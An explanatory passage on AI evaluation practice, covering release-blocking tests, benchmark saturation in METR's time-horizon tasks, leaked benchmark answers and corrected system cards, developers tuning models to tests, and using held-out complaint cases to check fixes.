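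For the most serious failures, a developer may prefer false alarms to missing one. It can choose a few tests in advance that will block a release if the model fails them, and run those enough times to get reliable results. A failure on any other test can then prompt someone to read the transcripts.

Tests in a battery often share a judge model or a piece of software, so their results aren't independent. If a shared judge becomes stricter, 40 scores may fall together even if the model being tested is no worse. Running an old model alongside each candidate helps detect this, because the old model's scores will fall too.

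### Tests that become too easy

Once a model passes nearly every item in a test, the test is a poor measure of how much better the next model is. In item-response theory, the information an item provides about a model's ability is *a*²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing and *a* is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. This is greatest when P is 50% and only about a thirteenth as much when P is 98%.

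Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of METR's 82 shortest tasks, which each take a person less than about four minutes. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that these results add almost nothing. By the formula, if all the tasks separate stronger models from weaker ones equally well, the 82 together provide about as much information as six tasks that the model passes half the time.

METR expanded its task set in 2026, but its February progress report already described the new set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost everything in it. In May, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June, it evaluated Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

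METR then relied more on information from the developer. It based its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on its own background knowledge, Anthropic's 212 scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. In November, METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, primarily because of one task and what Anthropic had told it. The conclusion may well be right, but an outside evaluator is less independent when its own tests are too easy.

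Developers have the same problem with their internal limits. Anthropic had set test scores below which it could rule out a model replacing a junior researcher, and Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore also surveyed 18 of its employees who used the model heavily, and none thought it could replace a junior researcher.

Harder tests take time to write, and AI doesn't yet help much in deciding what to measure. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

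Developers can keep a saturated test for regression testing, but they should stop counting it in an overall average, because many tests near 100% will hide changes in the others. In an example from Anthropic's guide, Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because the company's short coding tests didn't show the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then wrote new tests.

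### Leaked answers and tuning to the test

A published test can end up in a model's training data, or a model with a search tool can find the answers during the test. Anthropic revised its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding leaked answers to a web-research benchmark. It blocked more pages, reran the 11 affected problems, and reported that the model still got 8 right. Rerunning the problems was better than keeping all 11 or throwing them out, because the model could solve most of them without the leak.

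Developers can also get their own records wrong. Anthropic first reported that the only questions it had trained Opus 4.5 on from ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, were the public training questions. It later corrected the system card to say that the training data had also included questions from the public test set. The company replaced the public test scores in its chart with the only clean scores it had, which came from a separate set that isn't fully public and that it had not trained on.

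Private tests reduce this risk. METR runs its private tasks only through services that agree not to store data. But fewer outsiders can check a private test for mistakes. Anthropic found the camera typo in BenchCAD because the prompt was public, and suggested the correction to the benchmark's creators.

A developer can also tune a model to a test without training on the answers, for example by trying many versions and keeping the best scorer, as some companies did on LMArena. A test with few important items is especially easy to tune for. *How to game the METR plot* notes that a model could raise its time horizon by getting a few of the longest tasks right through luck or overfitting. The original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The update increased the number to 31, which makes it harder to raise the score this way.

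Anthropic says that, except where it notes otherwise, its alignment tests don't use the same prompts, tools or detailed scenarios as its training. This prevents direct copying between training and tests, but employees who know what the tests measure can still choose training methods that improve scores on them.

When a test comes from a complaint, the developer can give half of its cases to the people fixing the model and withhold the other half. If the pass rate then rises from 40% to 90% on the first half but only from 40% to 55% on the second, the model has mostly learned the specific cases it was fixed on, and users will probably keep running into the fault. The second half remains a fair check only while nobody uses it to decide what to change, so the developer will eventually need new cases and will have to run the older models on them too.
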